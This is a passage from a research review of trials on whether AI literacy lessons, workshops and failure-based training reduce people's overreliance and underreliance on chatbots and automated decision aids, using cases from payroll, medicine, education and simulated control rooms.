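The other experiment, by Morrill and Noetel in 2023, used a five-minute text. Puppart and Aru report that it reduced both overreliance and underreliance. If that result holds up, it is the most encouraging finding on short lessons, because extra suspicion alone can't lower both error rates.

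The Estonian trial may have turned out differently because its participants and AI were different. Lesson length can't explain the result, since both texts took about the same time to read. Morrill and Noetel studied university students. Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may not trust in the same way as they trust a language model. A simulated system usually gives only a recommendation, while ChatGPT also gives fluent reasoning that can make a wrong answer look sound.

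The Estonian data are compatible with a large fall in overreliance, so they don't contradict either earlier finding on that point. The results do conflict on underreliance, which fell in one trial and rose in the other. Resolving this would require larger trials that count both errors and have people use a current chatbot for their own work.

### Teaching people which questions to ask

A lesson can also try to steer people away from questions that a chatbot is likely to answer badly. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 592 Australian adults who had no university education and had used ChatGPT in the past six months. They resemble many non-technical workers in schooling and age (47 on average) more closely than students do, but they took part as members of the public with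 health questions, not as employees.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to watch a 3-minute 40-second animation, look through seven images with the same content, or see an unrelated infographic about healthy eating. The lessons classed general health questions, such as "What is gout?", as lower risk. They classed questions that need a clinician's judgment about a particular person, such as whether an uncle with gout should take corticosteroids, as higher risk. On their Sydney Health Literacy Lab teaching page, *What's the best way to use ChatGPT for health questions?*, the researchers similarly approve of asking ChatGPT to put information from a trusted source into simple words, but advise against asking it for a diagnosis.

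Afterwards, participants rated how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT seven different questions, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try").

| Average after each lesson | Animation | Images | Healthy-eating control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1–5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0–5) | 4.13 | 3.7 | 3.14 |
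| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

The animation lowered people's intention to ask ChatGPT higher-risk questions by about 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, but did not change their intention to ask lower-risk ones. So the lesson did not discourage all use of ChatGPT, even though trust in it fell. The Estonian trial found no such selectivity, but people here were selective about types of question rather than individual answers.

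The trial's test did not include any answers from ChatGPT, so participants had no errors to catch. The trial's registration, ANZCTR's *Evaluating educational interventions to support safe use of ChatGPT for health* (2024), gave the primary outcome as "Appropriate use of ChatGPT for health questions", but the published outcomes are participants' stated intentions. Immediately after learning which kinds of question to avoid asking ChatGPT, participants said they would avoid them, which shows that they understood the lesson. Ayre and colleagues acknowledge that people often fail to act on their intentions, and someone worried about a test result may well ask ChatGPT anyway.

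People also miss out on useful help when they avoid a question that ChatGPT would have answered correctly. The trial didn't examine how often that would happen, and it becomes more likely as chatbots improve. The lessons reflected what ChatGPT could do between November 2023 and May 2024. Ayre and colleagues note that it can now draw on real information sources, so a list of risky questions needs regular revision.

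The approach still has a practical advantage for employers, because an employee who knows not to ask a chatbot for legal advice on a dismissal doesn't need to recognise bad legal advice. But such a lesson doesn't help with wrong answers in permitted uses.

### Larger trials on persuasion

Two 2026 studies tested whether short lessons protect people from a chatbot that is trying to influence them. The larger, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), reports two randomised trials with 3,208 American online participants in total. Participants gave their views on a political topic, talked with a language model instructed to change those views, and gave their views again. Some first read a paragraph warning that language models can sound confident while being inaccurate, and that someone can instruct them to persuade or to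 present information selectively.

The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%), but the absolute shifts were modest, so this was a reduction of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The sample was large enough that the reduction is unlikely to be due to chance, and the effect was similar across topics ranging from housing policy to family values.

This finding doesn't transfer directly to wrong answers at work. The issues had reasonable arguments on both sides, so changing one's mind wasn't necessarily a mistake. Every chatbot was also trying to persuade, which makes the trials comparable to a seeded-error test with only errors. The trials can't show whether warned participants would also have resisted a chatbot that gave accurate, useful information. Overall trust in AI didn't fall significantly, which suggests that the warning didn't create general suspicion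 of AI, but people's ratings of AI can differ from how they act on its advice. Participants also read the warning just before the conversation, so it was more like a reminder at the moment of use than a course taken a month earlier.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge et al., 2026) tested a more ambitious lesson on 274 American adults online. Those who took the lesson played the part of a language model in training by predicting the next word in a text, imitating sample answers, and picking the better of two responses to earn a reward. The control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Both groups then chatted with a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

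The interactive lesson lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, but the 95% interval runs from 1% to 66%, so the true effect may be very small. The chatbot succeeded less often in all three situations, including the request to give to Save the Children. The lesson may therefore have made people harder to persuade of anything, although refusing to give to a charity is not an error in the way that rejecting a correct tax threshold is.

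The amounts people paid were one sign that the lesson may have made them more selective. Among those who paid, people who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity than the control group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). However, these averages leave out everyone who refused. Since the lesson affected who refused, the payers in the two groups may have differed from the start.

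### Do specific warnings work better than general ones?

Direct comparisons so far have found no clear advantage for more specific lessons over a general warning that AI makes mistakes. Specific lessons ought to work better, because a general warning gives people a reason to be careful without showing them where mistakes are likely.

In their second trial, Orchinik and Rand compared the general warning with one that also told participants which side the chatbot would argue for. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, not a significant difference (p = .86). But the margin of error on that difference is roughly 3 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of either warning. The added detail may also have told participants little, because the chatbot's side would become obvious within a few messages.

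*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) compared general and specific training, using a task in which answers could be better or worse. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Sixty online adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items by how useful they would be for surviving imagined emergencies, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then gave a final ranking. The researchers compared the final ranking with one by experts. Participants did the task twice before training and twice after it.

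All participants watched a short video about AI that also mentioned sycophancy. Then 28 learned five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned more about sycophancy and how to counter it, for example by keeping their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking the model for criticism and evidence.

Final rankings were no more accurate after the specific training than after the general training, and neither group's rankings detectably improved after training. The specific training made GPT-4o less likely to put a user's mistaken items in the same positions as the user had, but the model repeated just as many of the user's mistakes overall. With only 60 participants, all of whom had heard about sycophancy, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

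It does point to a way of reducing errors that the Estonian trial could not measure. People who learn to ask better questions may get fewer wrong answers from the chatbot. Longer lessons, such as the two-hour workshop for French pupils tested by Clerc et al. (2026), leave more time to practise this.

"Specific" meant different things in these comparisons. People can know which side a chatbot will argue for, or that it tends to agree with its users, and still not know which of its answers are wrong. The warning about unfamiliar data in Chiang and Yin's experiment came closer because it described a failure pattern, a type of task on which an AI system is wrong unusually often. None of these trials compared a warning about a failure pattern with a general warning while counting both the wrong answers people accepted and the right answers they rejected.

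A payroll clerk who has learned only that chatbots make mistakes has reason to doubt every answer, while one who has learned that this particular chatbot often gives last year's tax thresholds knows which few answers to check. The more specific lesson takes no longer to teach, but someone at the company has to test the chatbot first to find out what it gets wrong, and test it again when the supplier updates it.

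## Do longer courses work better?

Longer courses may help people question AI output more selectively, but there is little evidence that they reduce overreliance. In the best comparison, French pupils who attended a two-hour workshop used fewer badly written prompts and asked more follow-up questions than untrained pupils, but their use of good prompts hardly changed. In another trial, physicians with 20 hours of training still did much worse when a chatbot's advice was wrong, but the trial had no untrained physicians to compare them with. Studies of courses for nurses, teachers and other staff have mostly measured knowledge or self-ratings.

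### A two-hour workshop for French pupils

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues tested a workshop at a French middle school with pupils aged about 13 to 15. The workshop explained how language models generate text, why their answers can be wrong or incomplete, and why fluent writing is no reason to believe them. Pupils discussed common problems in chatbot answers as a class, then practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, and then tried it. The group judged the answer and, if necessary, rewrote the prompt or asked a follow-up question.

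Two days later, the pupils had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with help from a chatbot. The workshop had not covered these problems. Pupils from the same school who had not attended the workshop did the same exercise. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Three prompts were well specified, and the other three were underspecified, meaning they left out information the chatbot needed and so tended to produce vague or incomplete answers. Pupils didn't know about this difference.

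| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Well-specified prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Follow-up question asked after accepting an underspecified prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The groups differed significantly in how often they accepted underspecified prompts (p = .022), but not well-specified ones (p = .385). If the workshop had only taught blanket distrust, pupils would probably have turned down many more of the well-specified prompts too.

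The difference in follow-up questions was larger. In the first and third rows of the table combined, untrained pupils used an underspecified prompt and asked no follow-up question in about 48% of cases, compared with about 21% for trained pupils. Of the four steps to catching an error, the workshop seems to have helped most with the third, acting on a doubt. Clerc and colleagues interpret their results similarly.

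### Better judgment or more caution?

Trained pupils were also more selective about the chatbot's answers. Pupils in both groups were more likely to judge an answer correct if it came from a well-specified prompt, but the difference was larger among those who attended the workshop (p = .012). In the Estonian trial, by contrast, students rejected more right answers after reading the four-minute text.

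The evidence on prompts is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference was significant for bad prompts and not for good ones, but that doesn't establish that the workshop affected the two differently, and a direct test of this was not significant (p = .228). Trained pupils were also better on average at telling good prompts from bad (d′ of 0.53 against 0.28), but this difference too could be due to chance (p = .150).

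Clerc and colleagues found no difference in general readiness to accept prompts (p = .746). However, they measured it with β, an alternative to c that barely changes when people are poor at telling good prompts from bad ones. The acceptance rates in the table give a β of about 0.79 without the workshop and 0.81 with it, while c rises from about −0.62 to −0.35, a shift towards rejecting prompts. The workshop may therefore have made pupils more selective and more cautious.

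Extra caution at least did less harm to trained pupils. Untrained pupils scored about 4.3 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they kept it, while trained pupils scored about 1.6 points higher. Someone who can write a good prompt loses little by rejecting a good suggestion, so teaching people to write prompts may reduce the harm from underreliance even if it doesn't make underreliance rarer.

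### What the pupils' results leave open

The researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop by school timetable instead of randomizing pupils. They did not measure science ability beforehand, so the trained classes may have been better at science from the start. Their main statistical models account for each pupil answering several problems but not for pupils sharing a class. Classmates tend to resemble each other, so the p-values are probably too small.

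Absences are another problem. Roughly a quarter of the pupils who attended the workshop (27) missed the test, and the researchers excluded another 19 pupils who did not finish all six problems. Clerc and colleagues attribute the absences to end-of-year scheduling. If less motivated pupils were more likely to be away, the workshop would look more effective than it was.

The outcomes also measure overreliance only partly. A pupil can use a poor prompt and still recognise that the answer is poor, so rejecting a prompt is not the same as rejecting a wrong answer. Pupils' judgments of answers are a closer measure, but the researchers did not collect the conversations, to protect pupils' privacy. They instead used prompt quality as a stand-in for answer quality, after checking separately that underspecified prompts usually produced poor answers.

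An office worker could use the same skills. A payroll clerk who asks a chatbot for "the tax threshold" and receives a general explanation can often get the figure by asking again with the year and the type of tax. But the clerk would still have to check the figure against another source, which the workshop did not teach pupils to do.

### Trained physicians given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) did test responses to wrong answers. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy program covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial took place in summer 2025 and appeared in NEJM AI.

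Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult their usual references and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

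| Results in the preprint | Unaltered advice | Advice wrong in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These figures average all six cases, but the researchers altered the advice in only three. If both groups of physicians did equally well on the other three, the loss on the altered cases was about twice as large, at 28 points on the reasoning score. The averages also include physicians who never looked at ChatGPT's advice, so it couldn't have misled them.

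The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), bases the reasoning score on plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, the choice of a top diagnosis, and sensible next steps. The score therefore doesn't measure the rate of overreliance. A physician could accept a false diagnosis and still gain points for ordering the right tests, or reject it and lose points for missing something else.

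Physicians with 20 hours of training were still misled by wrong advice, but everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the results can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points instead of 14, in which case the course prevented almost half the harm. The course made no difference if they would have lost 14 points too. A later trial of on-screen signals, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also recruited only trained physicians.

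### How much did good advice help?

In an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the same team randomly assigned 60 trained physicians in Pakistan to work with or without access to a language model, and 58 completed the study. Those who could use the model averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (95% interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case.

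The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, which suggests that some of them rejected good advice or failed to ask for it, even after training. But physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases, according to the Pakistani university LUMS, so copying it every time would not have been ideal either. Ihsan Qazi, the LUMS professor who led the study, attributes this to warning signs and contextual factors that the model appeared to miss.

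In the later trial, physicians who received a wrong recommendation also missed out on a right one, so the gap between the groups combines the harm of bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice. Access to the model added about 27 points in the earlier trial, and physicians lost about 28 points on each altered case in the later one. The trials were not designed for this comparison, and their control groups differ, but physicians who saw wrong advice may have done about as well as they would have with no AI. To measure how much wrong advice misled them, the later trial would have needed a third group without access to ChatGPT.

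The earlier trial also had no untrained group, although its preprint presents the result as underscoring the need for AI education. The trial's registration (Akhtar, 2025, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*) required at least ten hours of training for everyone, and according to LUMS all the physicians completed 20.

An American trial may not be a sound substitute for the missing comparison. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without, and the difference was not significant. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* contrasts that result with later work and suggests that AI may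 help more when physicians also receive AI literacy training.

The scores do not support that explanation very well. Physicians with AI scored similarly in the two trials, 76% in the American one and 71% in the Pakistani one, but physicians without AI scored 74% and 43%. The Pakistani physicians had far more room to improve, so AI could have helped them much more whether or not they had taken a course. Besides training, the trials also differed in other ways, including the country and the AI model.

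### A lecture and an exercise for medical students

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do. They then ranked possible diagnoses for a patient, consulted a chatbot and ranked the diagnoses again.

Accuracy improved for 65 students, fell for 26, and did not change for 94. The students who did worst at first gained the most. Some of that gain would be expected even without AI, because people with unusually low scores tend to do better on a second attempt.

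Students whose accuracy improved or worsened rated the chatbot as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that the students did not appear to reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence, which they consider consistent with automation bias. The ratings are weak evidence for this, since a student who changed a ranking because of the chatbot would naturally call it influential, whether or not they could tell good advice from bad.

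All the students attended the lecture, so its effect is unknown. But the 26 students who got worse show that a lecture immediately before the exercise doesn't prevent people from being misled. Hayden and colleagues recommend adding a teacher-led discussion after the exercise, which would let students find out where the chatbot misled them.

### Courses for nurses, teachers and other staff

Studies of other occupations rarely count caught errors. The participants most like ordinary non-technical workers were trainees in a US Navy robotics program, described in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025). The program had two groups of 13. The first included Navy personnel and community college recruits, and the second was all Navy personnel. Most trainees had only a high school education. They completed six modules on using AI, including how to recognise when a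 system fails, and practised on simulated systems.

Scores on quizzes about the modules rose significantly, but scores on general AI literacy tests did not. The quizzes used the same questions before and after each module, which makes it easier to score higher the second time. The general tests were also flawed. On one question, trainees did worse after the course, and the most common answer marked wrong was that the biggest problem with opaque AI systems is that people may trust them without question. The researchers found that answer plausible and dropped the question.

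Bogart and colleagues recommend testing workers with realistic scenarios from their jobs. Scores on such a test correlated with performance on two of three other practical tasks, though the analysis covered only ten people. Trainees had to reason about AI systems, for example how vague maintenance reports would affect a model that predicts faults. The test did not measure whether they would accept a wrong prediction.

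For nurses, the evidence is mostly indirect. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* surveyed nurses at one Romanian hospital centre. Those with earlier training in AI governance were more likely to follow the correct procedure when using an AI warning system. The association weakened after the researchers adjusted for nurses' knowledge of AI law, and it was not significant in a further weighted analysis. This adjustment for knowledge could hide a real benefit, because a course may work by increasing knowledge. But the survey took place only once, and a nurse can follow procedure without catching a wrong alert.

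Chengdu Medical College in China has registered a randomised trial, *Effect of AI Critical Appraisal Training on Critical Thinking in Nursing Students*. The trial, listed as not yet enrolling, will compare training in appraising AI output with ordinary case-based teaching. Its planned outcomes are critical thinking, AI literacy and clinical reasoning.

In Taiwan, 18 health professionals attended a two-day workshop of about 16 hours on checking AI-assisted literature reviews against their sources. *Teaching the Atomic Sentence Method for Source-Verified, AI-Assisted Literature Synthesis* evaluated whether the workshop was practical, whether participants liked it and how their research ideas developed. The workshop's method addresses the kind of invented citations that embarrassed the lawyers mentioned earlier, so researchers could easily test it with a document containing a few false references.

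The evidence on courses for teachers has similar gaps. *AI Academy* (2025) describes a program for university instructors that measured only their self-assessed AI literacy. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) reports on an online course that taught 87 higher-education teachers to recognise AI's limitations, write prompts and evaluate responses. It notes a lack of evidence about how educators use AI after such training.

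A longer course doesn't guarantee better judgment. In *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026), students in a research methods and statistics course spent a semester using a chatbot set up to question them. Their subject knowledge and AI literacy improved, mainly on skills they had practised directly in the course. Their scores on a standard critical-thinking test did not improve. The pilot didn't measure how well they criticised the chatbot's output. Students tended to use the chatbot to confirm their thinking rather than extend it.

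### Intelligence analysts and AI-made images

A half-hour session on a different task, telling real photographs from AI-made images, gives the clearest sign that training can improve public servants' ability to discriminate. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), 32 US government intelligence analysts judged 40 images, attended a talk that pointed out typical faults in AI images, such as impossible shadows and waxy skin, and then judged 40 more.

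After the talk, analysts' ability to tell real images from fake ones (d′) rose by 0.36 (p = .003), with no significant shift towards calling images fake (p = .230). Unlike a general warning, the talk gave them specific faults to look for.

The size of the gain is less clear. Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, driven by real photographs. They compared two groups who saw the same two sets of images in opposite orders, and took the difference between the groups' improvements. But both groups attended the talk, so its effect cancels out, and the difference mainly reflects how much harder one set of images was than the other. Averaging the two improvements gives a gain of about 5.5 points, roughly 8 on AI images and 3 on real ones. Some of that may come from practice, because no group judged 80 images without the talk.

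Spotting AI-made images is also a different skill from judging AI advice. Learning to recognise waxy skin in a portrait doesn't teach an analyst to find errors in a chatbot's summary of a document.

### Which designs compare trained and untrained people?

None of these studies of longer courses compared trained and untrained people on seeded errors.

| Study and training | Separate untrained group? | Wrong AI answers included on purpose? |
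|---|---|---|
| Clerc and colleagues: two hours, pupils | Yes, by class | No, but half the suggested prompts were poor |
| Qazi and colleagues: 20 hours, physicians | No | Yes |
| Earlier trial in Pakistan: 20 hours, physicians | No | No |
| Hayden and colleagues: lecture and exercise, medical students | No | None reported |
| Bogart and colleagues: six modules, Navy and college trainees | Only for some tests, five people each time | No |
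| Kamali and colleagues: half an hour, intelligence analysts | No, the same analysts before training | AI-made images, not AI advice |
| Puppart and Aru: four minutes, Estonian students | Yes, randomised | Yes |

Some teachers report that students rely on AI more selectively by the end of a course. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) gives informal observations of students who became frustrated by AI failures halfway through a course. By the end, they accepted suggestions in areas where they had checked the AI's competence, but verified or overrode it when more was at stake. The paper calls for a randomised trial with an untrained group, a group taught only facts about AI, and a later test of what people actually do.

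Such a trial would need to be much larger than the existing ones. Judging by the margin of error in the preprint by Qazi and colleagues, it would take about 240 physicians to have an 80% chance of detecting a course that halved the 14-point loss. Half would be trained, and each group would be split equally between right and wrong advice. An employer with several hundred staff could run a similar trial by training a randomly chosen half first and testing everyone before training the rest.

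## Does it help to practise on the system's own errors?

Practising on a system's own errors can help people predict where it will fail, and it has made operators in simulated control rooms check more carefully. There is less evidence that it makes people more accurate when they use a chatbot. In one study of a language model, people who learned its failure patterns became better at predicting its mistakes, but in another such study, they did not answer more questions correctly.

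Failure-pattern teaching shows people which types of task their own system often gets wrong, such as tasks involving new tax thresholds for the payroll clerk. It should help most with noticing suspicious answers, a skill that general lessons do little to improve.

### How to turn errors into lessons

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a complete onboarding method and tested it on people. Researchers first give the system cases with known answers and record which ones it gets wrong. For one of their tasks, they also recorded how well 25 people did with and without the AI, because people don't need training on weaknesses they already allow for.

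The next step is to find patterns. Software represents each task as a list of numbers, so that similar tasks lie close together, and searches for clusters where people would do better by changing how they use the AI. When every decision is simply right or wrong, the score for a cluster is

gain = errors under people's current habits − errors if they followed the rule for that cluster

The rule is either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it, so a cluster can show where the system is strong or where it is weak. A language model then describes each cluster in words, and the software looks for counterexamples that could improve the description. In one case, the first draft mentioned highways at night but not that the roads were empty. A picture of a busy city street at night showed that this detail was missing.

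Each description then becomes a guideline, such as "don't use the chatbot for tax thresholds that changed this year", and people practise applying it. In the lessons by Mozannar and colleagues, the learner does a task from one cluster with the AI's answer on the screen, then finds out whether they and the AI were right. The learner then sees the guideline for the wider pattern, more examples, and how accurate people and the AI are on such tasks. At the end, learners repeat the lessons they got wrong. The last step is a test on new tasks, which compares people who had the lessons with people who didn't.

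People can use a pattern in the AI's errors only if they can recognise it before they know the answer. In one of the studies, participants had to say whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light. An information card listed the AI's accuracy as 62% on images with one to four traffic lights and 86% on images with none. Someone who can't see whether there is a light doesn't know which figure applies. The card's figure for images without cars (83%) is easier to use.

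### Better results with images than with exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues recruited online participants from several countries. Some did the traffic-light task with help from an image-recognition model. Others answered multiple-choice exam questions in a range of subjects with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
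| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points (p = .042) and made no detectable difference on exam questions. The margin of error on the exam result is nearly 5 points either way, so the lessons may have helped slightly there too. All participants, with or without lessons, had read the information card, so the studies measured only what the lessons added to it.

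Participants may have improved on traffic lights mainly by accepting more of the AI's right answers, rather than by relying less on its wrong ones. They pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 25.5% of images after the lessons, compared with 16.5% without them. The main results don't report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately.

It is also uncertain whether learning the patterns made the difference. Another group practised with feedback on examples that a different algorithm had chosen, but never learned about the wider patterns. Its members averaged 80.4%, which Mozannar and colleagues point out was not significantly better than having no lessons, but it was also not significantly worse than the full lessons. Ordinary practice with feedback may therefore provide much of the benefit.

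Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons why the lessons didn't help on the exam questions. The first is that GPT-3.5 was far better at them than the participants, so people who had learned to distrust it on a subject may still have had no better answer of their own. The second is that GPT-3.5 gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer. Some of these explanations expressed uncertainty, so people may already have known when to be careful.

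### Which patterns are worth teaching?

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had failed with the language model. One possible reason was that its errors had no patterns, or only small ones that were too numerous to remember. To find out, they defined two measures:

coverage = wrong answers in the pattern ÷ all wrong answers

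error ratio = wrong answers in the pattern ÷ right answers in the pattern

A pattern with high coverage accounts for many of the system's errors, while one with a high error ratio separates the errors well from the right answers. Suppose a payroll office tests its chatbot on 200 questions and finds 20 wrong answers. The office could describe where those errors occurred in several ways.

| Pattern | Wrong answers | Right answers | Coverage | Error ratio |
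|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any question about tax | 18 | 102 | 90% | 0.18 |
| Tax thresholds that changed this year | 12 | 18 | 60% | 0.67 |
| Thresholds for people with two jobs | 3 | 1 | 15% | 3.00 |

The pattern "any question about tax" covers nearly all the errors but also more than half of the right answers, so teaching it would be little better than a general warning. The pattern for people with two jobs is very reliable but rarely comes up. Thresholds that changed this year are the best choice for a lesson. If a clerk who had been accepting every answer started rejecting all the answers in that pattern, the overreliance rate would fall from 100% to 40%. The underreliance rate would rise from 0% to 10%, because the clerk would also reject 18 of the 180 right answers.

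The share of errors a lesson covers also limits how much it can help. The other eight wrong answers don't fit the pattern, so a clerk who has learned only this guideline has no new reason to doubt them.

Stringham and colleagues treated a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that at least one answer in three was wrong. They note that a lower threshold may make sense where mistakes are dangerous, as in medical diagnosis. On a set of 4,900 school maths problems sorted by curriculum topic, five topics met the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo and held 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, a later model, only one topic did, with 11.2% of its errors. (The researchers left out one topic with 0% accuracy because it was such an outlier, although it would be an obvious one to warn people about.)

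They also examined the exam questions that Mozannar and colleagues had used. Every maths subject met the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo, as did two health subjects, which accounted for 36.7% of the errors in health. So the model's errors did have patterns that people could have learned.

Another possible reason was that participants had learned inaccurate descriptions. Stringham and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could rediscover patterns they had found, and scored the methods' descriptions from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The method from the earlier study scored 3.25 at best, and a description that scores 3 often leaves out something important. A simpler method, which gave GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and asked what they had in common, scored as high as 4.47.

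### Predicting failures without getting more answers right

Poor descriptions can't fully explain the earlier result, because Stringham and colleagues taught the same descriptions to 20 new people and found an improvement on a different measure. Participants said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions, would not use it, or were unsure. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at anticipating when the model would fail, and the effect was large (p = .0009, d = 0.88).

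The study had no group without lessons, and everyone saw the same questions twice, so some of the gain could come from practice. The participants were also far from typical office staff. The researchers first tried six online workers, but trusted only two of them to have understood the task, and in the end recruited doctoral students in language processing and their friends. However, participants without graduate-level training in computer science gained more than the others (20 percentage points against 11), which is encouraging for non-technical workers.

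The lessons made some predictions worse. Accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary maths, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think participants applied the descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't clearly fit. Each figure comes from very few questions, since 20 questions covered 15 categories, but the risk of overgeneralising is plausible. A clerk who has learned that a chatbot gets new tax thresholds wrong may start to doubt its answers about pension rules too.

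Stringham and colleagues argue that the accuracy of a person working with AI is the wrong measure for this kind of teaching, because someone may correctly decide not to use a model for a statistics question and then get the question wrong alone. That could explain why people got better at predicting failures in one study but didn't get more answers right in another. In an office, a payroll clerk could look up the figure or ask a colleague, so a correct prediction would be more useful than it is in an exam. But the employer still needs the payslip to be right, and better predictions don't guarantee that. The two studies also had different participants, so no one has yet shown that the same people improved on one measure and not on the other.

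### Experiencing a failure during training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested a simpler approach, in which trainees experienced the system's failures without studying any patterns. In the experiment, 24 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, half of them also experienced two faults that the aid failed to detect, while the other half worked with an aid that made no mistakes. The experiment therefore measured what experiencing failures adds to a general warning.

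In the test that followed, 80% of the students who had only been warned overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such misses in training. By the second missed fault, the gap had almost closed (22% against 18%), presumably because the first had taught the warning-only group what the others had learned in training, where a mistake did no harm.

The benefit did not extend to other kinds of error. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, about three quarters of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which trainees experienced wrong diagnoses instead. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check more often for faults that the aid had missed. This suggests that practising on wrong tax thresholds may not prepare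 payroll staff to notice when a chatbot's summary leaves out an employee.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of participants in the earlier experiment followed a wrong diagnosis. They add that people who had never experienced a failure were more inclined to accept the aid's diagnoses without checking them properly.

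The clearest evidence that experience reduces overreliance comes from a larger experiment with the same simulation. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) randomly assigned half of 88 engineering students to receive a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All the students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis, 2 followed the final one, compared with 9 of the 44 others.

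Only 11 people made the mistake, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The change in behaviour behind it was small but lasted through the whole two-hour session. In the groups with 20 correct diagnoses, students who had met an early failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. The extra checks did not add significant time.

Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading that contradicted it, but four of them seem not to have taken in what they saw. Training that only persuades people to check more often won't prevent this kind of mistake.

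*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Reichenbach and colleagues' result is compatible with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two of the students who had experienced a failure still followed the wrong diagnosis.

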